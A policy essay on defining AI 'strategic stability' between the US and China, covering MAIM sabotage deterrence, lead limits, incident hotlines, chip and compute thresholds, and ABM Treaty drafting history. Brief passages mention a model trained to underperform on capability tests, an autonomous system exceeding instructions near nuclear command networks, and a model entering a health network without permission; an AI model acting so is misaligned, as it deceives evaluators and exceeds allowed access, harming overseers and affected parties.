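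It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. According to Abecassis, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because it can raise the rival's costs, show that others are willing to go further and push developers towards less risky methods. They expect MAIM to give governments some years in which they could build a better system.

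The most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also warn that constant suspicion could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives governments intermediate steps and reasons to talk.

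That reply holds only if governments would seriously consider such attacks anyway. Mazarr thinks they mostly would not, because advanced AI will arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment at which one side gains total control. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that China would act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements, but they show that someone can find each step of the argument more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

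Mazarr's alternative is for both governments to pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and harden those projects so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over either winning the race or slowing it. Resilience fits the phrase "neither side gains by attacking" more literally than MAIM does, but the two approaches conflict because MAIM requires projects to remain vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects are hardened until cyberattacks and sabotage stop working, only the threat of missile strikes remains. A drafter who wrote "neither side shall have reason to attack" without choosing between these approaches would let one government treat a reinforced data centre as a contribution to stability and the other treat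 it as a breach.

The country in the lead has more to lose from sabotage, so it has reason to prefer a pledge against attacks. The country behind may want to keep the threat of sabotage, which can slow a rival it can't match. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to use that threat, because China can hope to catch up. If the lead doubled, the weaker side would have a stronger motive to attack, though perhaps less ability. If the lead reversed, the former leader might no longer want to ban sabotage.

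### Limiting the lead or limiting the threat

A government worried about a rival's AI may fear the rival's lead itself or what the rival could do with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a kind of assurance for each fear. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, the leading country agrees not to get too far ahead. Under a sovereignty guarantee, it may get further ahead but agrees not to endanger its rivals' independence or nuclear deterrents.

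Suppose country A's best models are a year ahead of country B's, and the two have agreed that the lead may not grow. If A extends the lead to two years but builds no new weapons, it breaks this balance-of-power guarantee but would keep a non-threat guarantee. If A stays one year ahead but builds a missile defence that could stop the missiles B has left after a first strike, it keeps the balance-of-power guarantee but would break a non-threat guarantee.

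Both kinds of guarantee need a way to check compliance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that records how the chip is used. The second processor could certify that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or the model's design. It could also block forbidden uses. Nobody has yet built a version that rival governments would trust, and the proposal depends on international oversight of how the devices are made.

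Aarne and Petrie list seven ways to preserve a balance of power. Governments could cap what goes into AI models, such as computation and data, or the total computing power in their data centres. They could cap the capabilities that models show in tests. They could share access to leading models, give one another a veto over new projects, or move all frontier development into a joint project. They could also keep their military forces near current levels, so that better AI would not quickly lead to more drones.

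A cap on training computation is fairly easy to verify, but better algorithms would let developers train more capable models within it. The country with more computing power could run more AI systems to search for those algorithms. A cap on tested capabilities targets the gap more directly, but a developer might train its model to underperform on the tests. Even with identical models, a country with more chips could run more copies.

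Aarne and Petrie describe two options for a non-threat guarantee. A country could promise not to develop technology that would undermine another's nuclear deterrent. The ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence are a precedent for restricting a known technology of this kind. It could instead promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack, which would also protect countries without nuclear arms. Aarne and Petrie suggest that developers might one day train a military drone to refuse offensive missions and prove they had done so, but consider this one of their most speculative ideas.

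The first promise is hard to verify because the most dangerous technology may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Checking for it could mean monitoring a country's entire research system. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments could certify that their models lack particular capabilities, but doubt that anyone could list all the worrying ones in advance.

In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives reasons to think that nuclear deterrents are harder to undermine than this suggests, even with AI that far exceeds human ability. A defender could cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, or choose its response at random so that nobody could predict it. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory.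 An attacker would also have to rely on a vast operation that it could never fully test, and a single failure might mean losing several cities.

If Fearon is right, a non-threat condition could survive a large change in relative capability, because a large lead in AI would not remove the other side's ability to retaliate. But Fearon accepts that AI could weaken some countries' current nuclear forces and provoke them to build more. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence altogether. Karl Mueller, in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A government might therefore strike first because it wrongly believed its deterrent was vulnerable.

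Aarne and Petrie expect leading countries to strongly prefer a non-threat guarantee, since it lets them keep most of the benefits of AI. A country that is behind would rather preserve the balance, and it has reason to press for this early because it might be too weak to insist on anything by the time a new technology threatened its deterrent. This is a commitment problem, because the side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later.

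The weaker country may also reject a balance fixed while its rival is ahead. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would hand control of dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. A cap that froze today's AI lead would invite the same objection.

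A smaller lead isn't always safer, either. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz also reviews, technology races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. A government that leads by a few weeks has more reason to cut corners on safety than one that leads by two years. Mazarr nevertheless argues that the United States should invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, because it would be less likely to take desperate measures if it were confident in its position.

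If the lead doubled, a balance-of-power agreement would be breached or need a new limit. A non-threat agreement could remain in force, but the weaker country would find it harder to check and enforce. If the lead reversed, the two governments would have reason to swap positions, with the former leader now wanting limits on the gap and its rival preferring a promise that restricted only threatening uses. A text that named one country as the leader would become useless, while a limit on both countries would still have a clear meaning, though the new leader might no longer want to keep it.

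### Accidents that look like attacks

If a US or Chinese autonomous system malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or was hacked, and then interfered with the other country's nuclear command network, leaders there might have minutes to decide whether the rival government had ordered an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals to address this danger from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one the two countries could use the same term while allowing their systems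 different degrees of autonomy.

Jiang also warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity on its networks, and that the other country could interpret the response as an attack and retaliate before anyone had worked out what had happened. A message that the first action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation might give both sides time to stop.

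The other side has to receive the message and believe it, though. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has pointed to Chinese officials' refusal to take American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Freeman thinks Chinese officials may wait days for the leadership to agree on a response. An agreement to create a channel is therefore weak evidence of stability. Quick answers to regular test calls would be better evidence, and an exchange during a real incident would be better still.

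Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of AI power. This limits what they can do about a race but makes them easier to keep when the balance changes, since neither government has promised to give up an advantage.

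Both sides have reason to want this kind of stability. The leader doesn't want a malfunction in one of its powerful systems to start a war, and the trailing country wants warnings about systems it may not understand. They will differ over how much to disclose. If the lead doubled, the weaker side would probably find the other's incidents harder to interpret, so it would need more information just as the leader became warier of giving it. If the lead reversed, they would swap roles as the main source and recipient of warnings, but they would still be trying to preserve the same condition.

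This condition does not fit easily with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who carried it out. But a government that expects covert sabotage has little reason to accept that a strange failure in its data centre was an accident. If drafters combined both ideas in one agreement, the threat meant to discourage racing would make reports through the incident channel less believable.

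### AI in Chinese writing on strategic stability

Chinese officials and scholars connect AI to strategic stability in more than one way. The foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms-control department. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes, China warned that AI could worsen strategic miscalculation and damage "global strategic balance and stability". At a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, also linked military AI to strategic stability, miscalculation and conflict escalation, AsiaOne reports. Both statements are fairly close to the narrow, nuclear sense of the term, although the word "balance" in the position paper leaves room for claims about relative strength.

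Other writers use the term much more broadly. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises an essay that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign-policy think tank, published during the week of the May summit. The essay names AI as an area where China and the United States need "constructive strategic stability". It warns that losing control of AI could cause security problems in the nuclear, biological, information, financial and social domains, and argues that only these two countries can lead the world towards effective governance.

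In *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, Zhu (2026) quotes Fred Teng, the president of an American public-affairs institute, as saying that "AI is now part of strategic stability". The quotation shows that Chinese state media were willing to publish this usage, but it doesn't establish government policy. Teng's list of dangers includes automated fraud and convincing deepfakes, which have little to do with a nuclear first strike.

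Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, writing about the relationship itself, argues that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become unless they share guardrails. This resembles the old argument about arms races. But Cai also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and China's government says that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. If "stability" covers the whole relationship, Beijing could reasonably cite American chip restrictions as a source of instability, and Washington could say the same of Chinese espionage against American AI companies.

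Not every Chinese expert wants such a broad agenda. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow areas of shared risk, including malfunctions that one side could mistake for an attack. The White House also used the phrase in a broad sense in May, so it would be wrong to treat the broad meaning as Chinese and the narrow one as American.

The broad meaning can appeal to a leading country because it doesn't limit what that country's companies build, and to a country that is behind because it treats trade barriers and access to technology as questions of stability. If the lead doubled, both could keep using the phrase while complaining more about each other. If the lead reversed, each could adopt the other's complaints under the same text.

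### A condition that each side can meet separately

A stability condition that each side can meet on its own may survive a change in the lead better than one defined by their relative position. Each government can keep humans in charge of cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, whatever the other's models can do, but neither can keep the gap between their capabilities small by itself. If the two agree that neither may lead by more than six months, and the weaker country then stops training new models for a year after an accident, the stronger country could end up in breach simply by continuing its normal work.

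By this rule, preventing misread accidents looks like the most durable choice, although a hotline works only if the other side answers. A non-threat condition does fairly well. Each country can refrain from building certain weapons and protect its own nuclear forces, but the security of those forces also depends on what the other develops. MAIM does worse, because each side's security depends on the other remaining vulnerable. A bounded lead does worst, and a steady relationship is too loosely defined to test.

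The US–Russian record gives the rule only partial support. The 1990 clauses that each government could act on separately held up better than the one on offence and defence. But each could also meet the ABM Treaty's limits separately, and the United States still withdrew. So a drafter also has to ask whether the side that grows stronger will still gain from keeping its part. Even if one nuclear power had much better AI, both would still benefit if neither mistook an accident for an attack. But a country that had just learned how to build a decisive weapon might see less benefit in a promise not to build one.

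## Writing definitions tight enough to check

An operational definition is one that both sides can check. A duty to report "serious AI incidents" doesn't meet that standard, because each government can decide for itself what is serious. A duty to report within 24 hours whenever an AI model enters a computer network without the network owner's permission comes much closer. It would have covered the OpenAI model that entered an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, even if Washington thought the model had done little harm.

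The drawback of precise terms is that they become outdated. Governments have set numerical thresholds for missile defences, AI chips and training runs, and each time the technology changed faster than the rules.

### What a checkable definition gains

Governments that have to agree on a number soon discover their other disagreements. In 1990, Washington and Moscow avoided this by agreeing on an "appropriate" relationship between offence and defence, without numbers. They later tried to separate permitted missile defences from forbidden ones by the speed of the target missiles used in tests. The Americans proposed a limit of 5 kilometres per second and the Russians 3, because Washington wanted to protect its new defence programmes and Moscow wanted to restrain them. They took almost four years to settle the dispute, but they did so before signing.

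A numerical limit also lets one side show that the other has breached it. Radar can measure a target's speed during a missile test, so a government that accuses the other of using too fast a target can point to data. No similar measurement can show that the relationship between offence and defence is inappropriate, so that accusation would be a matter of opinion.

Precise terms also make it harder for the stronger party to quietly reinterpret an agreement. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the ABM Treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based lasers and other defences that used new physical principles, though earlier administrations had read the same words as a ban. Moscow could not prevent the change, but Congress refused to fund tests that relied on it, and the Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993. Nobody could reinterpret the treaty's limit of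 100 interceptors this way. A government that wanted more had to violate the treaty, renegotiate it or withdraw, and when the United States withdrew, it had to give Russia six months' notice.

Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that verifiability generally trades off against accuracy. Finke studies the conditions under which governments might loosen a limit on AI. If the condition is a fixed date, both sides can easily see when it has arrived, but its arrival is little evidence that AI has become safer. Progress in safety research would be more relevant but much harder to measure. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to try to meet the letter of a condition, whatever its drafters intended.

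### The 1997 line between missile defences

The ABM Treaty limited defences against "strategic" ballistic missiles, broadly those the two superpowers could fire at each other's territory. It allowed theatre defences, which protect troops and cities from shorter-range missiles, as long as neither side gave them the ability to stop strategic missiles or tested them "in an ABM mode". The treaty didn't define "strategic" or "in an ABM mode".

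At first this did little harm, because both governments had listed the missiles they meant in a companion agreement. The one with the shortest range was a Soviet submarine missile that flew 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s both sides had retired their older, shorter-range submarine missiles, while China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the old standard could therefore make a defence against the Chinese missile count as a defence against strategic missiles. The 1,400-kilometre figure was correct for the arsenals of 1972, but it became misleading because it stayed the same while the missiles changed.

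Iraq's missile attacks in the 1991 Gulf War increased American interest in theatre defences, and in 1993 the Clinton administration opened talks to settle the dividing line. The table follows the Congressional Research Service's account.

| Issue | American position | Russian position | Agreed in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of target missiles in tests | up to 5 km/s | up to 3 km/s | up to 5 km/s |
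| Range of target missiles in tests | no limit at first | up to 3,500 km | up to 3,500 km |
| Speed of interceptors | no general limit | up to 3 km/s | no limit, but different rules above 3 km/s |
| Test of compliance | what a system has shown in tests | what a system could do | mainly tests, with each side judging its own faster systems |
| Number and location of deployed systems | no limits | limits tied to the threat | a general principle, without numbers |
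| Space-based interceptors | no ban at first | ban | ban |

Each proposed figure was tied to particular weapons. Strategic missiles reach at least 7 kilometres per second and the Chinese missile reached about 5, so the American proposal left room for defences against the Chinese missile without tests against strategic ones. Moscow's proposed limit on interceptor speed would have allowed the US Army's THAAD system, at about 2.8 kilometres per second, but ruled out Navy designs with speeds of 4 to 4.8.

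The two sides, together with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, signed the result on 26 September 1997. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covered slower interceptors. It permitted a system if its interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second and its targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second and had a range of no more than 3,500 kilometres. The parties also agreed to measure speed in coordinates that rotate with the Earth. The ground at the equator moves at almost half a kilometre per second, so an interceptor fired eastwards there at 2.8 kilometres per second would exceed 3 if one side used a frame that didn't rotate.

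The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) applied the same limits on targets to systems with faster interceptors, but meeting those limits did not automatically make a system legal. The preamble added that theatre defences would not pose "a realistic threat to the strategic nuclear force of another Party", and the articles obliged the parties to discuss any concerns. The Clinton administration insisted that Russia had no veto and that each country would judge its own systems. Some Russian observers thought the two countries had to agree before Washington could deploy such a system. The old dispute therefore continued where the numerical limits did not settle whether a system was legal.

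The numbers closely fitted the American programme. Five of its six main theatre defences fell under the rules for slower interceptors. Washington declared that it had no plans for sea-based interceptors faster than 4.5 kilometres per second, and the sixth defence, a Navy system, reportedly flew just under that speed. Critics in Congress feared instead that American engineers would weaken future systems to avoid arguments with Russia.

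The 1997 agreements never took effect. The Clinton administration had promised to send them to the Senate once Russia ratified START II, a treaty on nuclear cuts. Russia approved both START II and the 1997 agreements in early 2000, but according to the Arms Control Association, the Senate never approved the 1997 agreements. By then the United States was seeking wider changes to the ABM Treaty so that it could defend its whole territory, and it left the treaty in June 2002.

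Many opponents in Congress wanted to end the whole treaty, so it would be wrong to blame the precise figures for this, but the figures did give them something specific to attack. In 1995, 22 Republican senators praised Washington's original one-line test as "clear and logical" and complained that further detailed limits would turn the treaty into one on theatre defences as well. Clinton and Yeltsin had also accepted that the numbers might not last. In their joint statement of March 1997, published in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, they said the technology "continues to evolve" and promised further consultations.

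### Chips built to fit under the line

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The original rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, which BIS calculates by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

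Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both thresholds, so the company made versions with slower communication, the A800 and H800, and sold them in China. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* notes that the 2022 rule impeded large clusters of chips but never limited the performance of the individual processors Chinese companies could buy.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the definition. It dropped the communication threshold, so a chip that scored 4,800 needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data with other chips. It also added a threshold for performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS described this as a way to "preempt future workarounds", such as replacing one large chip with several small ones that each score below the limit. According to Export Compliance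 Daily, officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. CSET's *BIS 2023 Update Explainer*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that density separates newer, more efficient chips from older ones.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. BIS's lower tier of controls began at 2,400 for chips of moderate density and at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20's density was about 2.9, so neither rule covered it. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a chip half the size, the density would have been 5.8 and the chip would have needed government clearance.

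The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which helps a company run a finished model for many users. The 2023 definition did not cover memory. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20, then reversed course in July.

By January 2026, the score at which BIS would normally refuse a licence had risen more than fourfold in little over two years. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This made Nvidia's H200 eligible, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20 according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*.

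Technical progress explains only part of that. Nvidia also lobbied for the change, and the Trump administration weighed the trade-off differently from its predecessor. But progress made the higher number easier to defend, because the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the H200 as one generation behind.

Limits on individual chips also did not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power from a data centre in another country. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies avoiding its limits this way. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score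 of 12,000,000, or roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold simply by spreading the chips across several buildings.

BIS could make each of these changes alone, and the first took a year. The demarcation talks took almost four years because two governments had to agree, and the agreements still needed ratification. A shared AI stability concept with fixed numbers could become outdated as fast as the chip rules and be as hard to amend as the ABM Treaty.

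### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a limit or trigger based on the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate this number before training begins from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. This makes a compute threshold more practical than a capability test, which needs a finished or partly trained model. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have adopted thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

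| Rule | Threshold | Consequence of crossing it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI (2023) | 10^26 | developer reports training and safety tests to the US government | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | 10^26, closed models only | exporter needs permission to send the model's weights to many countries | BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026 |
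| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | developer publishes safety information and reports critical incidents | the law took effect in January 2026 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | regulators presume that the model poses systemic risk | duties for developers began in August 2025, and powers to fine them were due to follow a year later |

Political decisions ended the two American federal thresholds before anyone could tell whether the number worked. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced the control on model weights, the learned parameters of a trained model, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text remained in the regulations until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November.

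For those eighteen months, companies could not be sure which provisions still applied. The Diffusion Rule had restated some older chip controls, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS had to issue guidance in May 2026 to confirm that one of them, from 2023, was still in force. So a precise number can be less informative than a vague one if it appears in a text that its author no longer applies.

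The thresholds still in force lose their meaning as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP today, a threefold annual gain would reduce the computation needed for the same capability to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A developer could then match a model at the American threshold while barely crossing the European one.

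A cap meant to hold capability at a fixed level would have to fall ninefold over those two years. If the drafters left it at 10^26, by the end it would permit models that would have needed 9 × 10^26 at the start. Finke imagines governments raising a cap in steps as AI becomes safer, but even an unchanged cap permits more capable models over time.

The drafters also could not write a fixed rate of decline into the agreement and never revise it. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of about five to fourteen months. After two years, the model that once needed 10^26 FLOP might need as little as 3.6 × 10^24 or as much as 3 × 10^25, an eightfold difference. Their data also end in 2023, before AI systems took on a large share of AI research.

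Hardware thresholds have the same weakness. A data centre at BIS's new threshold could perform about 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second. Running continuously at full speed, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about five months and 10^26 in a little over four years. That looks like a tight restriction on frontier training now, but after two more years of threefold annual efficiency gains, the same five months would be enough to train a model that would need 9 × 10^25 FLOP today.

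### A lead in months or in points

A concept that limits how far one side may get ahead needs a way to measure the lead. Finke assumes American models are around seven months ahead of China's, citing Emberson (2026). Other recent measures differ. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks. In October the research group Epoch AI put downloadable models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

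These figures measure slightly different things. Raschka and Epoch AI compare downloadable models with closed ones, which only roughly approximates a comparison of China with the United States. Benchmark scores also leave out models that companies keep for their own use, so a country could extend its real lead while the published gap stayed the same.

The unit used to limit a lead matters as much as the data. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a seven-month lead is 14 × 7/12, or about 8 points. A limit of 8 points and a limit of seven months would therefore be equivalent at signing, but not once the pace of progress changes. If progress sped up, for example, an 8-point lead would amount to less than seven months.

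| Pace of progress | Lead in points | Lead in months | Limit of 8 points | Limit of seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 8 | 7 | kept | kept |
| 28 points a year | 8 | 3.5 | kept | kept, with room to spare |
| 28 points a year | 16 | 7 | breached | kept |
| 7 points a year | 8 | 14 | kept | breached |

If progress doubles in speed, the leader would rather measure the lead in months, because it could then get 16 points ahead without a breach, while the weaker side would prefer points. If progress slows by half, they would swap preferences. A text that limited "the lead" without naming a unit would let each government choose the one that suited it while claiming to apply the agreed words.

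Even a lead stated in months is ambiguous. It can mean how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. If the leader gained its 8 points in three and a half months but the follower is improving by 14 points a year, the lead is three and a half months by the first definition and about seven by the second.

### Absolute and relative measures

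An absolute measure, such as 10^26 FLOP or 5 kilometres per second, stays the same whoever is ahead. Each side can check its own compliance without knowing what the other has built, which is a considerable advantage between rivals. But the measure's meaning depends on the surrounding technology, so the drafters have to keep asking whether it still marks what they cared about.

Unlike an absolute measure, a relative one changes with the technology. The January 2026 BIS chip rule uses both. Its performance limit of 21,000 is absolute, but an exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. If American purchases double, so does the permitted number. The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, but presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.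 As more developers pass that threshold, it covers models well behind the frontier and fits the definition less well.

A relative measure needs a point of comparison, which a rival may be able to change. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the Diffusion Rule exempted closed models above 10^26 FLOP if they were less powerful than the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened American export controls by releasing a stronger open-weight model. In a bilateral agreement, such a link would let one side change the other's limit without negotiating.

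Absolute measures usually suit a condition that each side can meet separately, such as keeping humans in charge of cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Relative measures make more sense for a limit on one side's lead, but they require each government to reveal enough for the other to compare them, and the government that is ahead has more to lose by doing so.

### Using more than one indicator

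Whether a definition joins its indicators with "and" or "or" can matter more than the numbers. The 2022 chip rule restricted a chip only if it crossed the performance threshold *and* the communication threshold, so Nvidia could escape the rule by changing one feature. In 2023, crossing the performance threshold *or* the density threshold was enough. The 1997 agreement on slower interceptors also used "and", but this made the rule stricter because a system had to meet all three conditions for automatic approval. A drafter should therefore join restriction triggers with "or" and exemption conditions with "and".

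Using more indicators catches more evasion but also produces more disputes. If an agreement treated a large enough lead on any one of three benchmarks as excessive, one side could almost always find a benchmark on which the other was too far ahead. Negotiators could limit these disputes by using the measure that is easiest to check to start a review and a more accurate one to decide the outcome.

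The United States used a similar approach for the ABM Treaty. In 1972 a Pentagon official told the Senate that non-ABM tests should involve targets no faster than 2 kilometres per second and interceptions no higher than 40 kilometres. The United States later treated tests beyond those figures as needing closer examination, rather than as violations. For AI, Petrie and colleagues suggest that secure chips could require a standard capability test during any sufficiently large training run. Compute would determine which models to test, and the test would determine whether a model was too dangerous. The drafters should set the compute threshold low and revise it often, because a threshold that is too low would lead the two governments to run some unnecessary tests, while one that is too high would cause them to miss dangerous models.

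The checker also has to be acceptable to both sides. Under the January 2026 chip rule, an independent laboratory based in the United States must check every shipment's specifications before export, though it may test only a sample of the chips. Requiring a US laboratory is sensible for an American export rule, but Beijing would have little reason to accept it in a joint agreement.

### Putting the purpose in the text and the numbers in an annex

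Drafters can limit the harm from outdated definitions by stating the lasting purpose in the main text and the current numbers in an annex that the parties can amend more easily. The main text of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans all toxic chemicals except those intended for permitted purposes, such as medicine or industry, and an annex lists particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor. In 2019, after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, the members added that family of chemicals to the annex without renegotiating the treaty. The main text already banned their use as weapons.

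An AI agreement could follow the same pattern. Its main text might commit each side not to let an AI system attack the other's nuclear command networks without a human order. The annex could then list the cyber tests that identify models capable of such an attack, each test's version and threshold score, and the conditions under which developers must run it. Each entry should also record when the parties set the threshold and what capability they thought it indicated. Without that record, officials five years later couldn't tell whether a score above the threshold was still meaningful.

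The 1997 agreements show why the drafters must also state how the purpose and the numbers relate. A slower interceptor system that met the numbers was legal, and no one had to ask whether it threatened Russia. Faster systems also had to meet the numbers, but that did not make them legal, and the parties disagreed about who would decide. If meeting the numbers is enough, a company can build a harmful model just under the line without breaking the agreement, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just under the export limits. If the purpose can override the numbers, the stronger side regains some of the freedom to reinterpret that the numbers were meant to remove. A reasonable compromise is to permit a model under the line unless one side gives specific evidence that it defeats the stated purpose. The two sides would then have to examine the model together before either acts.

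Besides a rule on who may change the numbers, the annex needs one for what happens if the parties can't agree on new ones. If the old numbers stay in force, the side that benefits from outdated numbers has a reason to delay. If they lapse, only the purpose remains, and the two governments are back to arguing about what it means.

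## Leaving the wording open on purpose

Two governments can write numbers into an agreement only if they agree on what the numbers should measure. When they don't, drafters can deliberately leave terms open so that each side can accept them under its own reading. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, a phrase they usually credit to Henry Kissinger, who negotiated for the United States with both Moscow and Beijing in the early 1970s.

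The main argument for open wording is that without it there would probably be no agreement. Washington and Beijing could argue for years over whether an AI agreement should limit the lead or the threat. Open wording lets them start with what they already agree on, such as warning each other about accidents. It also avoids writing a temporary balance of power into the text, so a government that later grows stronger has no outdated figure to attack.

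Precise terms can also expose secrets. If two governments agree on a list of cyber tests that show when a model could break into nuclear command networks, each learns something about which attacks the other fears. Secrecy was already a problem in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. Soviet diplomats would not supply figures for their own missiles, so both delegations used American figures.

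Drafters also cannot foresee every case. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to consider how the parties have applied it. American and Chinese officials who had handled ten AI incidents together would know much better than today's drafters what "incident" should mean.

### Four ways to leave a question open

Negotiators can write parallel texts, in which each side records its own position. In the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, China declared that Taiwan was one of its provinces. The United States said only that it "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain there is one China. Negotiators can also do this more subtly through translation. In the English text of the communiqué that established full diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States again "acknowledges" the Chinese position, but the Chinese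 text uses 承认, which usually means "recognises".

Two governments can also agree to stay silent. From 1960, Washington had to consult Tokyo before bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. American officials didn't think this covered warships calling at Japanese ports, and they would neither confirm nor deny what the ships carried. Japanese governments came to understand the American position and chose not to press the question. The silence protected American military secrets and spared Japan's leaders a fight with voters who opposed nuclear weapons. It lasted until the United States took nuclear weapons off its surface ships in the early 1990s.

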